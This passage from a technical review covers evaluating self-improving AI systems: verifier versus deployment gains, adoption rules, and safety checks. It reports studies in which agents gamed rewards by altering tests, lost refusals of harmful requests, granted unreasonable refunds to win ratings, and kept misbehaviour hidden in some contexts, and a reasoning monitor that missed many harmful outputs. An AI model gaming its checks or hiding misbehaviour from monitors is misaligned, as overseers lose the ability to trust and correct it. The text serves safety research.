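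The guarantee is weaker for systems that take many actions in a row, such as driving policies. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that, without any assumption about how the environment responds, a mixture of policies can always reach local stability, meaning that no small change of policy would help. A completely different policy might still do much better in the same environments. Stronger guarantees require limits on how much the environment changes. Mandal notes that it is hard to verify that these limits hold, and that they can fail when opponents adapt.

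### Verifier gain and deployment gain

Builders who must decide on one update need to know whether it will still be an improvement after deployment, even if the loop never settles. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, call this property *improvement fidelity*. They compare two gains for a proposed change from an old policy π to a new one π′:

verifier gain = *V*(π′) − *V*(π),

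deployment gain = *J*(π′; *M*[π′]) − *J*(π; *M*[π]).

*V* is the verifier score. *J*(π; *M*[π]) is the true performance of π in *M*[π], the world as changed by deploying π. An update is a *reversal* if its verifier gain is positive and its deployment gain is negative. All three updates in the retraining table are reversals.

How large the deployment gain appears depends on how much of the world a test allows to respond. Suppose an old driving policy scores 70 in traffic that is used to it, and a new one merges more boldly:

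- *Nothing responds.* Traffic behaves as it did around the old policy, and the new one scores 76, a gain of 6.
- *The environment responds.* Nearby cars brake when the new policy merges, and its score falls to 72, a gain of 2.
- *Other agents adapt.* Drivers learn to close the gap before the car can merge, and its score falls to 67, a loss of 3.

Wang and colleagues call these levels *direct*, *actor* and *strategic*. Comparing neighbouring levels shows where the gain was lost. Here the immediate response removes 4 points and the later adaptation removes another 5.

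### Accurate on average, wrong on every update

Builders often check a verifier by its average error over many systems. Wang and colleagues prove that this average can be almost zero while the verifier is wrong about every update the loop proposes.

Suppose 100 policies have true values 0, 1/99, 2/99 and so on up to 1. The verifier scores 98 of them perfectly but swaps the scores of two neighbours, worth 50/99 and 51/99. Its error is 1/99 on each of those two, so its mean error over all 100 is about 0.0002. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.99999 with the true one. If the current policy is the better of the two neighbours and the proposer always suggests the other, the verifier gain is +0.01 but the deployment gain is −0.01, so the verifier is wrong on every proposal.

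The example is contrived, and the loss from the mistake is only 1% of the range. But proposers often make small changes to the current system, so the true differences are small and a small error can make the worse system look better.

A limit on the verifier's largest error gives better protection than a low average error. If the verifier is within *e* of the true value for every policy, its estimate of any gain is off by at most 2*e*, so a true gain larger than 2*e* will still look like a gain. For example, if every score is accurate to within 1 point, an update that adds 3 points will appear to add at least 1.

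Builders should also measure the verifier's error on the kinds of updates the loop proposes. Suppose they check the verifier on a broad set of updates, but the loop proposes only a particular fifth of them. A bound by Wang and colleagues implies that the mean error on the proposed updates can differ from the measured mean by as much as two standard deviations. In their controlled simulations, errors and reversals increased as the proposals moved further from the updates used for checking.

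### How often the verifier chose wrongly

To see how much this matters in practice, Wang and colleagues set up 90 decisions, 30 each in Leduc poker, Kuhn poker and Melting Pot. The two poker games are much simplified, and Melting Pot is a collection of environments in which several agents interact. Each decision offered a fixed set of updates and the option of keeping the current policy. In 51 of the 90, none of the options the verifier rated best was truly among the best, even counting ties.

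When the verifier picks the wrong option, that option may still be almost as good as the best one. Wang and colleagues therefore measure *regret*, the deployment gain of the best option minus that of the chosen one. If the verifier's error on every gain is at most *e*, the regret is at most 2*e*.

A further experiment with Leduc poker varied how long the opponents had to adapt. After one step, 2.5% of the updates that the verifier favoured had made the agent worse, compared with 51.7% after eight steps. A short trial would therefore have missed most of the reversals. Poker probably exaggerates the problem, because opponents profit directly from finding an agent's weaknesses, while people who benefit from a system may adapt in ways that help it.

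### Spending a small budget of realistic tests

Letting the world respond in every test would be too expensive, so Wang and colleagues developed PIVOT-KG, a method for choosing which updates to test realistically. It works as follows:

1. On a separate set of past decisions, run both the verifier and the realistic test. Estimate how much the two gains typically differ, how these differences are correlated between updates, and how noisy the realistic test is.
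2. For the new decision, score every candidate with the verifier and add the typical difference. This gives an expected deployment gain and a level of uncertainty for each candidate.
3. For each untested candidate, calculate how much a realistic test would be expected to reduce the regret of the final choice, and divide by the cost of the test.
4. Test the candidate with the highest result. Run the old and new policies from the same starting state, with the same random events and the same initial opponents.
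5. Update the estimates for that candidate and for any others whose differences are correlated with it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out. Then adopt the candidate with the highest expected gain, or keep the current policy if no candidate is expected to improve on it.

The third step can favour a candidate that looks bad. Suppose A has an expected gain of 3 points and B of 2, each with a standard deviation of 2, while C has an expected gain of −2 with a standard deviation of 6. If tests are exact and the estimates are independent and follow bell curves, testing A or B improves the final choice by 0.4 points on average. Testing C improves it by 0.7, because C has a realistic chance of being much better than the others. If C's standard deviation were only 2, testing it would improve the choice by almost nothing.

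Wang and colleagues compared PIVOT-KG with a baseline that spreads the same number of tests evenly over the candidates, without regard to their scores. Brackets give 95% intervals:

| Setting | Tests per decision | Regret, even spread | Regret, PIVOT-KG | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 [0.014, 0.064] |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 [0.000, 0.006] |
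| Melting Pot | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 [−0.784, 3.401] |
| HighwayEnv driving | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0380 [0.0300, 0.0474] |

The method clearly helped in Leduc poker and in the driving simulator HighwayEnv, where it cut regret by 87%, but it made almost no difference in Kuhn poker. The Melting Pot result is unclear because the interval includes both a large improvement and some harm. In another Melting Pot condition, with five tests and less time for the other agents to adapt, the method did worse than the even spread (1.610 versus 1.035).

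The driving result also came after two inconclusive attempts, in which each decision had five possible actions and two tests. With only one test, the method had more regret than the baseline. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the experiment with eight candidates, fitted the method on 40 decisions and tested it on 120 others. The main comparison in a second driving simulator, MetaDrive, was also inconclusive.

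Some of the improvement in driving may come from corrected scores rather than better-chosen tests. In the earlier driving attempts, PIVOT-KG used corrected verifier scores for untested candidates, while the baseline used raw ones, and the redesign may have kept that difference. In the games, both methods used the same correction, so those comparisons measure only the choice of tests.

Testing the right candidates is also not enough if the tests are noisy. In 97% of the 90 game decisions, PIVOT-KG tested at least one of the two candidates that mattered most. But the test noise it assumed averaged 14 times the gap between the verifier's two top-ranked candidates, so one test could seldom tell them apart.

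The first step may be the hardest to carry over to a real self-improvement loop. In these experiments, the new decisions involved the same kinds of updates in the same positions as the past ones, so the method could learn a typical error for each. When a coding agent proposes a new kind of edit, there are no past decisions from which to learn its typical error.

### The realistic test is also a model

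All of these experiments took place in simulation, and the realistic tests used the same simulator that defined the ground truth. A team testing a real car has no guarantee that its simulated drivers will react as real ones do.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. It replaced nuPlan's rule-based cars with cars controlled by a model trained on real traffic. On the Test14-hard scenarios, the planner PDM-Closed had beaten the planner PlanTF by 75.2 to 60.3 in rule-based traffic, but PlanTF won by 73.4 to 67.3 in the learned traffic. PDM-Closed is partly based on the formula that controls the rule-based cars, which may explain some of its advantage in rule-based traffic.

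The learned traffic resembled real traffic more closely on several measures, such as how near cars came to colliding, so its ranking is probably the better guide. But about 5% of its cars left the road, while none of the rule-based ones did. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that when the tested car departed from the log, learned traffic models caused far fewer collisions than recorded traffic, but still markedly more than when the car followed the log. A self-improving planner is likely to run into this problem, since it may discover ways of driving that are rare in the recordings.

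A team can check whether its choice of planner depends on the traffic model by testing with more than one. Peng and colleagues found that a third planner, Diffusion Planner, beat PlanTF in both kinds of traffic, by 8.5 points with the rule-based cars and 2.3 with the learned ones. That makes the choice between these two more reliable than the choice between PlanTF and PDM-Closed, although both traffic models could still be wrong in the same way.

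## Checking properties the verifier does not score

A system can keep its gains on new tasks, with a new verifier and after deployment, and still have lost a property that nobody measured. For example, a coding agent that fixes more bugs may have stopped asking before it deletes files. The tests described so far would reveal this only if asking affected the score.

### Why unscored properties change

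The adoption rule keeps an update because of its score, and the update's other effects come with it. Some of these effects are predictable. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, work out how training that favours successful behaviour affects safety. Let *s* be 1 for safe behaviour and 0 for unsafe behaviour, and let *w* be the weight that training gives each behaviour, which is larger for more successful ones. Their derivation implies that

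change in the safe share = Cov(*s*, *w*) / average of *w*.

The covariance, Cov, is positive if safe behaviour tends to get more weight, negative if it tends to get less, and zero if safety and success are unrelated.

Suppose an agent asks permission before half of its risky steps. It succeeds 60% of the time when it asks and 70% when it doesn't, because some requests go unanswered. If the agent then trains only on its successes, the weight *w* is the success rate, which averages 0.65, and its covariance with asking is −0.025. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives a change of about −0.04, so the share of risky steps at which the agent asks falls from 50% to 46%. If the success rates stay the same, the share falls to 18% after ten rounds, even though no rule penalises asking.

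The formula covers only behaviour that the system already shows, but an edit can also introduce new behaviour. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with Hyperagents, a system that rewrites its own improvement procedure. Some of the benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, so the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. If a benchmark doesn't test security, nothing in the loop selects against such an instruction.

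Properties that start near their maximum are especially at risk of getting worse. If an agent refuses 99% of harmful requests, random side effects can lower that rate much more than they can raise it.

### Telling a loss from a harmless change

Most unscored changes are harmless, such as an agent writing shorter comments or reading files in a different order. Even a lost skill isn't always a safety problem, as Gong and colleagues point out, though it may matter to someone who relied on it. Builders should therefore write down, before the loop starts, which properties matter and which direction of change in each would be worse.

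Checking some properties takes two measures. An agent that refuses every request has a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones, but it is useless. A fall in refusals is an improvement only if the requests are harmless, so builders need to measure refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests.

### Safety behaviour in agents that improve themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement *misevolution* when it departs from what was intended and leads to undesirable or harmful results. They looked for it in four parts of an agent: its weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

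In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and stored strategies from its attempts. In the workflow experiment, an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B solved programming exercises. The weights stayed fixed in both. Shao and colleagues then gave the agents requests for malicious code, and also tried adding a short warning to the instructions:

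| Part that changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

With memory, refusals fell by 45 points, but successful attacks rose by only 20, because many of the answers that replaced refusals still didn't do what the attacker wanted. Measuring only refusals would overstate the harm.

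The improved workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers, then used them to produce a final one. That last step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which helps with programming exercises but also selects for the most complete malicious code.

Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. Safety fell in every model. They repeated the training for 200 steps, testing safety every ten, and found that it declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute-Zero.

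Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, found a similar decline in three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model with two self-improvement methods for 500 steps and tested it on 520 harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. The rates then levelled off, so a self-improvement loop can settle at a point where the model refuses considerably fewer harmful requests than it did at the start.

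*Memory.* The experiment with the coding agent compared a prompt containing stored strategies with a shorter prompt, so the extra text itself might have caused the change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this explanation. They used ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, the two memory methods whose gains proved hard to reproduce, and filled the memories only with harmless tasks. Unsafe behaviour increased in all seven models they tested. For five of the models, they also replaced ReasoningBank's memories with extra instructions of the same length. The average shares of harmful tasks that the five models carried out, calculated from the reported results, were:

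| Tasks | No memory | With memory | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| Household robot (simulated) | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

The content of the memories therefore caused the increase. Most memories describe how to get something done, and few describe when to stop. Retrieving more of them made the agent less safe, even though each was harmless by itself.

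Part of the increase may come from greater skill rather than less caution. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had changed from safe to unsafe. In the household tasks, 18 to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, changed mainly because the memory had corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had already been willing to carry out the harmful task but had failed. The result is still more dangerous, but teaching the agent to refuse more often would address a different problem.

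Memories of refusals limited the unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a 100-round simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had inferred that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety fell sharply. The size of the drop is uncertain because the test used only ten queries at a time, but checking only rounds 1 and 50 would have missed it.

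*Tools.* Shao and colleagues had agents write a tool for one task and reuse it on a second task where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe. The experiment did not compare these agents with agents that did not keep their tools, so it can't show how much of the risk came from self-improvement.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) ran personal-assistant agents through a series of ordinary tasks and let them rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools. It then froze the agents and compared them with copies that had never changed. The improved agents completed 47% of the final test tasks, compared with 36% for the copies, but failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none.

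Those 720 tests exaggerate the difference, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the improved agent failed and the unchanged one did not. Across all tasks tried in the search, the improved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged copies failed 833 (24%). Even that gap may be too large, since the search kept revising tasks to widen it. Tools caused the most failures in the final tests. For example, one tool that an agent wrote for itself removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default.

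### From cheating to wider misconduct

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by altering a test so that it passes. This makes the score wrong, and a model that learns to cheat may also start to misbehave where there is no score to gain.

In November 2025, Anthropic examined this risk in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, using the kind of reinforcement learning it uses to build its own models. Gong and colleagues cite evidence in their survey that agents' reward hacking in such training spread to wider misbehaviour, and conclude that builders should test accepted updates independently.

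Anthropic tested several remedies, including preventing the cheating itself, making safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. A model that cheats with permission should not also learn that breaking rules is rewarded.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour without removing it, so that it appears only in particular contexts. A model might behave well in ordinary conversation and badly in settings that resemble its training. Safety tests should therefore include agent tasks similar to the loop's own, as well as chat questions.

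Tests do not always detect the wider effects of learning to cheat. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. On their main test, both this model and a comparison model trained without the cheating examples gave misaligned answers 0% of the time. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active in the model trained to cheat, which they describe as suggestive evidence that the feature could give early warning. Teams with access to a model's internals could track such a feature alongside its behaviour, though a rise in activity would be a reason to investigate further, not proof of misconduct.

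### Fewer problems solved in many tries

A loop can also make a model's solutions less varied. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If the model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving that problem at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose that before training, a model has a 20% chance per try of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving another 20. Training raises the chance to 80% on 50 problems but reduces it to zero on the rest.

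| Tries per problem | Problems solved before training | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 40 |
| 4 | 47 | 50 |
| 16 | 78 | 50 |
| 64 | 80 | 50 |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this kind of crossover in several model families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers did better than the original models when given one try, but worse when given many. The original models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. The researchers concluded that this training makes good solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas learning from a stronger model can add them.

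*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that this limit is general, and argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. A curriculum usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. This could help because a model earns no reward from a hard problem it never solves, but skills learned on easier problems may help it solve the hard one for the first time.

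High values of *k* can also make the original model look better than it is. If it has a 1% chance per try of guessing a numerical answer without sound reasoning, it has a 92% chance of guessing it at least once in 256 tries. This is less of a concern for programming problems, where a lucky guess rarely passes a good set of tests.

The training in the table above helps someone who uses only the model's first answer, but a self-improvement loop that generates 64 candidates and keeps the best one now solves 50 problems instead of 80. If the trained model also proposes the next updates, the loop may stall because the model has stopped producing the unusual candidates the loop needs.

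### Where safety behaviour held

Self-improvement does not always erode safety. Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. They tested safety on 1,418 unsafe requests from five sets, using two automatic judges of harmfulness. After training, the models reasoned better, and their safety stayed the same or improved.

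The covariance formula offers an explanation. Whether a line of reasoning solves a maths problem may have little to do with whether it is safe, so favouring successful reasoning would leave safety unchanged. The formula also implies that agents would become less safe if unsafe shortcuts save them time. But safety fell in Absolute-Zero, which also trains on problems with checkable answers, so checkable rewards are not enough to preserve safety. Cho and colleagues studied one stage of training, with a penalty for moving away from the initial model, and their results may not carry over to a loop with many rounds.

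The best evidence for a longer loop comes from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which language models repeatedly edited small permission-checking programs, mostly to make them cheaper to run. The tests counted unauthorised actions and checked that permitted work got done, so a program could not pass by refusing everything. In the main study, loops that ran the full tests on every candidate ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of testing.

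A second experiment changed the rules partway through, so that someone could withdraw a permission without the program's records changing. Some programs had become more efficient by remembering earlier permission decisions, and these then acted without authorisation. Loops that kept using old test scores still had an unsafe program in place in 22 of 48 runs, although the archive in each of those 22 runs also contained a correct one. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the archives with the new tests, the loops chose correct programs in all 48 runs and continued to do so for 40 more rounds.

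In these experiments, the verifier scored safety directly. The results show that a loop can preserve a safety property it tests, but give no reason to expect the same of untested ones.

### A panel of unscored measures

Builders can watch the remaining properties with a fixed *panel* of measures that play no part in choosing updates:

1. Before the loop starts, choose the measures and write down what counts as a loss on each. A coding agent's panel might include refusals of harmful and harmless requests, actions without permission, attempts to cheat, and pass@k at a high *k*.
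2. Run the panel several times on the starting system to find out how much the results vary by chance. Use this to set the loss that will stop the loop.
3. Run the panel on a copy of every saved generation, with its memory and tools. Delete the copy afterwards, or the system may store lessons from the test.
4. Keep the panel's tasks, results and transcripts where neither the system nor the proposer can read them.
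5. Decide in advance which version will run if the loop has to stop.

The panel should measure behaviour, because the stated values that Stroganov found in self-written prompts do not show how a model acts. An agent's written reasoning is more useful but still incomplete. Das and colleagues built a monitor to read this reasoning, and it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the harmful outputs that involved self-written tools, where the fault can be in the tool's code while the reasoning looks harmless.

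The team should also compare each generation with the starting system to catch drift. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a loss of 1% per generation adds up to about 40% after 50 generations. With 500 harmful requests and a starting refusal rate of 98%, the first 1% loss lowers the rate by about 1 point, which is about the standard error of the comparison. After five generations, the total loss is 4.8 points, or almost four standard errors.

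A panel of measures also produces false alarms. Running ten measures on each of 50 generations makes 500 checks, so a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 25 false alarms. Repeating each measure that raises an alarm on fresh tasks, and stopping the loop only if the measure fails again, reduces the expected number of false stops to about one if the errors are independent. The team should pause the loop while it repeats the test.

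For rare but serious behaviour, a single confirmed case should stop the loop, however small its effect on the average. Trials can miss such behaviour. If an agent attempts sabotage in none of 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Stopping the loop does not make the current system safe. Zhang and colleagues ran 84 trials that began with an unsafe program. In 14 of them, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original program restored safety. The fallback must also pass the current tests, because a program that was safe under the old rules may not be safe under the new ones. If no saved version passes, the system should stop running until one does.

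### When the panel starts to steer updates

A panel becomes part of the verifier once its results help determine which updates survive, even if the loop has no access to the panel. Suppose a team rejects each update that fails the panel and lets the loop try again. If every proposal is harmful but has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 proposals passes is 88%. The update that gets through has a good panel score because the team kept testing proposals until one passed.

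A stop rule has a weaker version of the same problem. Stopping once uses very little information from the panel, but a team that stops, changes the loop and restarts it many times gradually fits the loop to the panel.

Builders may still want safety checks inside the loop. *SAHOO* (2026), for example, combines drift detection with constraint checks as a system improves itself. Gong and colleagues also recommend security checks during selection to stop an unsafe shortcut before later versions inherit it. Builders who add these checks then need a second panel, with different tasks, to find out what the checks miss.

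Zhang and colleagues also tested the programs on new combinations of events that were not used to select them. After rescoring, all 48 programs passed the original tests, but only 43 were fully correct on the new combinations, and three acted without permission.

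## Deciding whether to adopt an update

An update that fixes some failures often breaks things that worked. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent that acts in rooms practised and then edited itself. Its completion rate on tasks it had never seen rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. When attempts before and after the edit were paired by task and random seed, 15.5% of pairs changed from failure to success and 11.9% from success to failure. More than a quarter of the earlier successes therefore became failures, although chance may explain some of the changes in both directions.

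### Splitting the change in two

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse this decision for agents that rewrite their scaffold, which they call the harness. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and *Z* is the share of attempts at which the current agent fails. The change in the average score then splits exactly into two parts:

overall change = *L* + (1 − *Z*) × (average change on tasks the old agent solved).

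*L* is the contribution from failed tasks, already weighted by the failure rate *Z*. If an update raises the score on failed tasks by 0.25 on average and *Z* is 0.4, then *L* is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a task that it fails 30% of the time counts as 0.3 of a failed task and 0.7 of a solved one.

For the agent in the rooms, treating each pair of attempts as a separate task gives *Z* = 0.584 and *L* = 0.155. The average change on solved tasks is −0.286, so the overall change is 0.155 − 0.416 × 0.286, or 0.036.

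Proposers usually work from failures, so they tend to raise *L* without accounting for the effect on solved tasks. Cai and colleagues control that effect by measuring *D*, the average absolute change on those tasks. If *D* is at most δ, the overall change is at least *L* − (1 − *Z*)δ, even if every change on the solved tasks is a loss.

### The two-part rule

Their *Two-Gate* rule adopts an update if its estimated *L* is at least τ and its estimated *D* is at most δ. The team must also choose these limits so that the guaranteed gain is positive:

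guaranteed gain = τ − ε_*L* − (1 − *Ẑ* + ε_*Z*)(δ + ε_*D*).

*Ẑ* is the estimated failure rate, and each ε is the margin of error of one estimate. Suppose the failure rate is 0.4, the required gain τ is 0.05 and the allowed change δ is 0.02. With margins of 0.01 for the gain, 0.01 for the change and 0.02 for the failure rate, the guaranteed gain is

0.05 − 0.01 − 0.62 × 0.03 = 0.0214.

| Margins of error | Guaranteed gain |
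|---|---|
| None | 0.0380 |
| As above | 0.0214 |
| Doubled | 0.0044 |
| Tripled | −0.0130, so the rule rejects the update |

These margins only illustrate the arithmetic. In the formulas Cai and colleagues derive, the margin for the gain can't be smaller than the margin for the failure rate, and the margin for the change must be at least ε_*Z*/(1 − *Ẑ*). With ε_*Z* = 0.02, the other two margins are at least 0.02 and 0.033, and the guaranteed gain falls to −0.003. Even with no other source of error, the team would need about 12,000 stored tasks, at 95% confidence for each estimate, for the rule to accept anything in this example.

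The number of runs is a bigger obstacle. To illustrate the effect of sampling error, Cai and colleagues assume 20,000 runs of each agent on every test task, including 1,000 failed ones, which comes to more than 40 million runs for one decision. The formulas require so many runs because they assume very little about how scores vary. Bounds that adapt to the measured variance, which Cai and colleagues suggest for further work, might need far fewer.

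The guarantee limits only the average change across tasks, so a small group of tasks can still suffer a large loss. An average change of 0.02 on solved tasks allows a loss of 0.40 on a group that makes up 5% of them. Cai and colleagues also give a stricter condition that limits the average change in every group above a chosen size. Protecting every group of at least 5% may take on the order of 20 times as many tasks.

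The guarantee also applies to the score, not to true performance. If every answer's score is within 0.01 of its true value, the guaranteed improvement in true performance is 0.02 lower, at 0.0014 instead of 0.0214.

### Many updates in a row

Even a good rule sometimes adopts an update that gains less than the rule guaranteed. Let β be an upper limit on the chance of this error in one round. Over many rounds, the chance of at least one such error is at most the sum of the βs, including those of rounds that adopt nothing, even if the rounds are not independent. If no such error occurs, the final system beats the starting system by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains.

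The limit after 50 rounds is 50% with β = 1%, which is not very reassuring. Lowering β to 0.1% reduces the limit to 5% and requires at most about 43% more tasks to keep the same margins of error.

β does not limit the share of adopted updates that are bad. If the rule adopts an update in only 2% of rounds and β is 1%, half of the adopted updates could fall short. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the expected share of adopted updates that are worse than the previous version by more than a tolerated amount. Losses within the tolerance don't count, so they can still add up. Twenty updates that each lose 0.4 points would cost 8 points without a single violation.

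Each time the team adopts an update, it has to collect new reference tasks. The stored results show where the old agent failed, but the new agent fails on different tasks. The old results also helped select the new agent, so they are likely to overstate its performance. If the team rejects an update, it may keep the current sample of tasks only if the next candidate does not depend on that sample.

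Collecting new tasks for every edit is expensive. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) allows a team to reuse one validation set for many edits if the team limits the family of possible systems before seeing the data and sets its thresholds without using the data. The margin of error then has to hold for every system in the family at once. With a standard bound, a family of a million possible versions needs almost five times as many tasks as a single version. A family of all 1,000-character programs written with 100 symbols needs about 1,250 times as many. Reuse is therefore much easier to justify for an agent that chooses from a short list of settings than for one that writes its own code.

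The guarantee shrinks further if users bring different tasks. Cai and colleagues measure this shift by *total variation*, the largest change in the share of any set of tasks, and subtract it from the guarantee in every round. Suppose the mix shifts by 0.01 per round and the loop adopts one update every three rounds, with a guaranteed gain of 0.0214. The total guarantee over three rounds is 0.0214 − 0.03 = −0.0086. The system may still be improving, but the guarantee no longer rules out a decline. If the update changes what users ask for, the team needs a limit on the size of that change before deployment.

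### Why the loop can stall near the top

A loop with a bounded score must eventually level off, but the two-part rule may stop it while real improvements are still available, because the rule treats the whole allowed change on solved tasks as a possible loss. Cai and colleagues prove that it can confirm an improvement only while

current score < 1 − (1 − *Z*)δ − ε_Σ,

where ε_Σ combines the measurement errors.

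Suppose an agent always solves 96% of tasks and never solves the other 4%. With δ = 0.02 and ε_Σ = 0.03, the ceiling is 1 − 0.96 × 0.02 − 0.03, or about 0.951, so the agent is already above it. The rule would reject even an update that always solved every task. More testing would raise the ceiling by lowering ε_Σ. A smaller δ would also raise it, but would disqualify more candidates.

Their alternative, the *Measured-margin* rule, replaces both limits in the formula with the candidate's own results:

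measured margin = *L̂* − ε_*L* − (1 − *Ẑ* + ε_*Z*)(*D̂*⁻ + ε_*D*).

*L̂* is the estimated gain on failed tasks, and *D̂*⁻ is the estimated average loss on solved tasks, ignoring any improvements on those tasks. The rule is to adopt an update if the margin is positive and *D̂*⁻ is below a set limit.

Suppose an agent solves 98.5% of tasks, and an update fixes a third of the remaining failures without breaking anything. The true gain is 0.005. With δ = 0.02, the two-part rule requires a gain of more than 0.985 × 0.02 = 0.0197 on the failed tasks, but fixing every failure would gain only 0.015. The alternative can accept the update if measurement errors reduce the margin by less than 0.005. On the same data with matching limits, it also accepts every update the two-part rule accepts.

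Cai and colleagues prove that any procedure that keeps false adoptions rare and accepts a real improvement at least half the time needs more candidate runs in the worst case as the current score approaches 1. For a fixed failure rate, halving the distance between the score and 1 at least doubles this worst-case minimum. The sample sizes they prove sufficient for their alternative rule grow faster, each roughly quadrupling when the distance halves.

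### Weak evidence or a proposer without good ideas

A loop that adopts nothing may have a proposer that no longer finds good updates, or tests that can't confirm them. To find out which, a team can measure how often the proposer produces a candidate that meets chosen limits on *L* and *D*:

1. Generate many candidates from the same system and the same history, without adopting any.
2. Run the current agent and every candidate, including those the rule rejected, on tasks that neither the proposer nor the rule has used.
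3. Count the candidates that clearly meet the limits and those that might, given the margins of error.

Suppose 30 of 100 candidates clearly qualify, another 25 might, and the sampling error is 10 points. The true share is then between 20% and 65%. If the rule accepts only one of the 100, the tests are the main obstacle and the team should spend more on evaluation. If the true share is instead at most 3%, a batch of four candidates contains a qualifying one at most about 11% of the time, so a better proposer would help more. If the range is very wide, such as 0% to 60%, the team needs more data to tell whether the tests or the proposer is the main obstacle.

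Cai and colleagues tried this on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, with GPT-5.4 mini as the fixed model. Three kinds of proposer each made 96 attempts to improve the scaffold. The adoption rule used 48 test tasks for each group of candidates. Candidates had to gain at least 0.05 on failed tasks, after weighting by the failure rate, and change by no more than 0.50 on solved ones. A later audit ran every valid candidate three times on each of 56 other tasks.

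| Proposer | Met the target in the audit | 90% interval | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | 37 of 96 | 14–65% | 2 |
| Revision without pass or fail results | 25 of 96 | 3–48% | 0 |
| Revision with pass or fail results | 33 of 96 | 13–56% | 0 |

Chance affects the audit estimates, so some of these 95 candidates may not qualify. Cai and colleagues examined three promising rejected candidates more closely and confirmed that one met the target. It succeeded in 89 of 168 attempts, compared with 56 for the current agent. Its estimated gain on failed tasks in the original tests was 0.146, but the lower end of the interval was only 0.038, so the rule had rejected it for lack of evidence.

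However, the allowed change of 0.50 is very loose. The current agent had failed 39 of the 56 audit tasks in that candidate's group, so an update could meet the target and still lower the overall score by about 0.10. The share of candidates that met the target therefore overstates how many were safe to adopt.

The experiment covers a single round and uses a related rule, with confidence intervals for the shares of tasks fixed and broken. Cai and colleagues did not run a loop through successive updates, so their theoretical results on accumulated gains, shifting tasks and the ceiling remain untested. They also prove that early success does not guarantee success in later rounds. In their example, two loops are identical through a successful first update, but then one produces another improvement and the other never does. If the loop stalls again after a team adopts an update, the team should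 therefore repeat the diagnosis.

### Simpler rules in use

Existing systems use rules that require less computation. Cai and colleagues describe four of the five systems below, and *GRASP* (2026) describes the fifth, which improves an agent's library of written skills.

| System | Rule for adopting or keeping an update |
|---|---|
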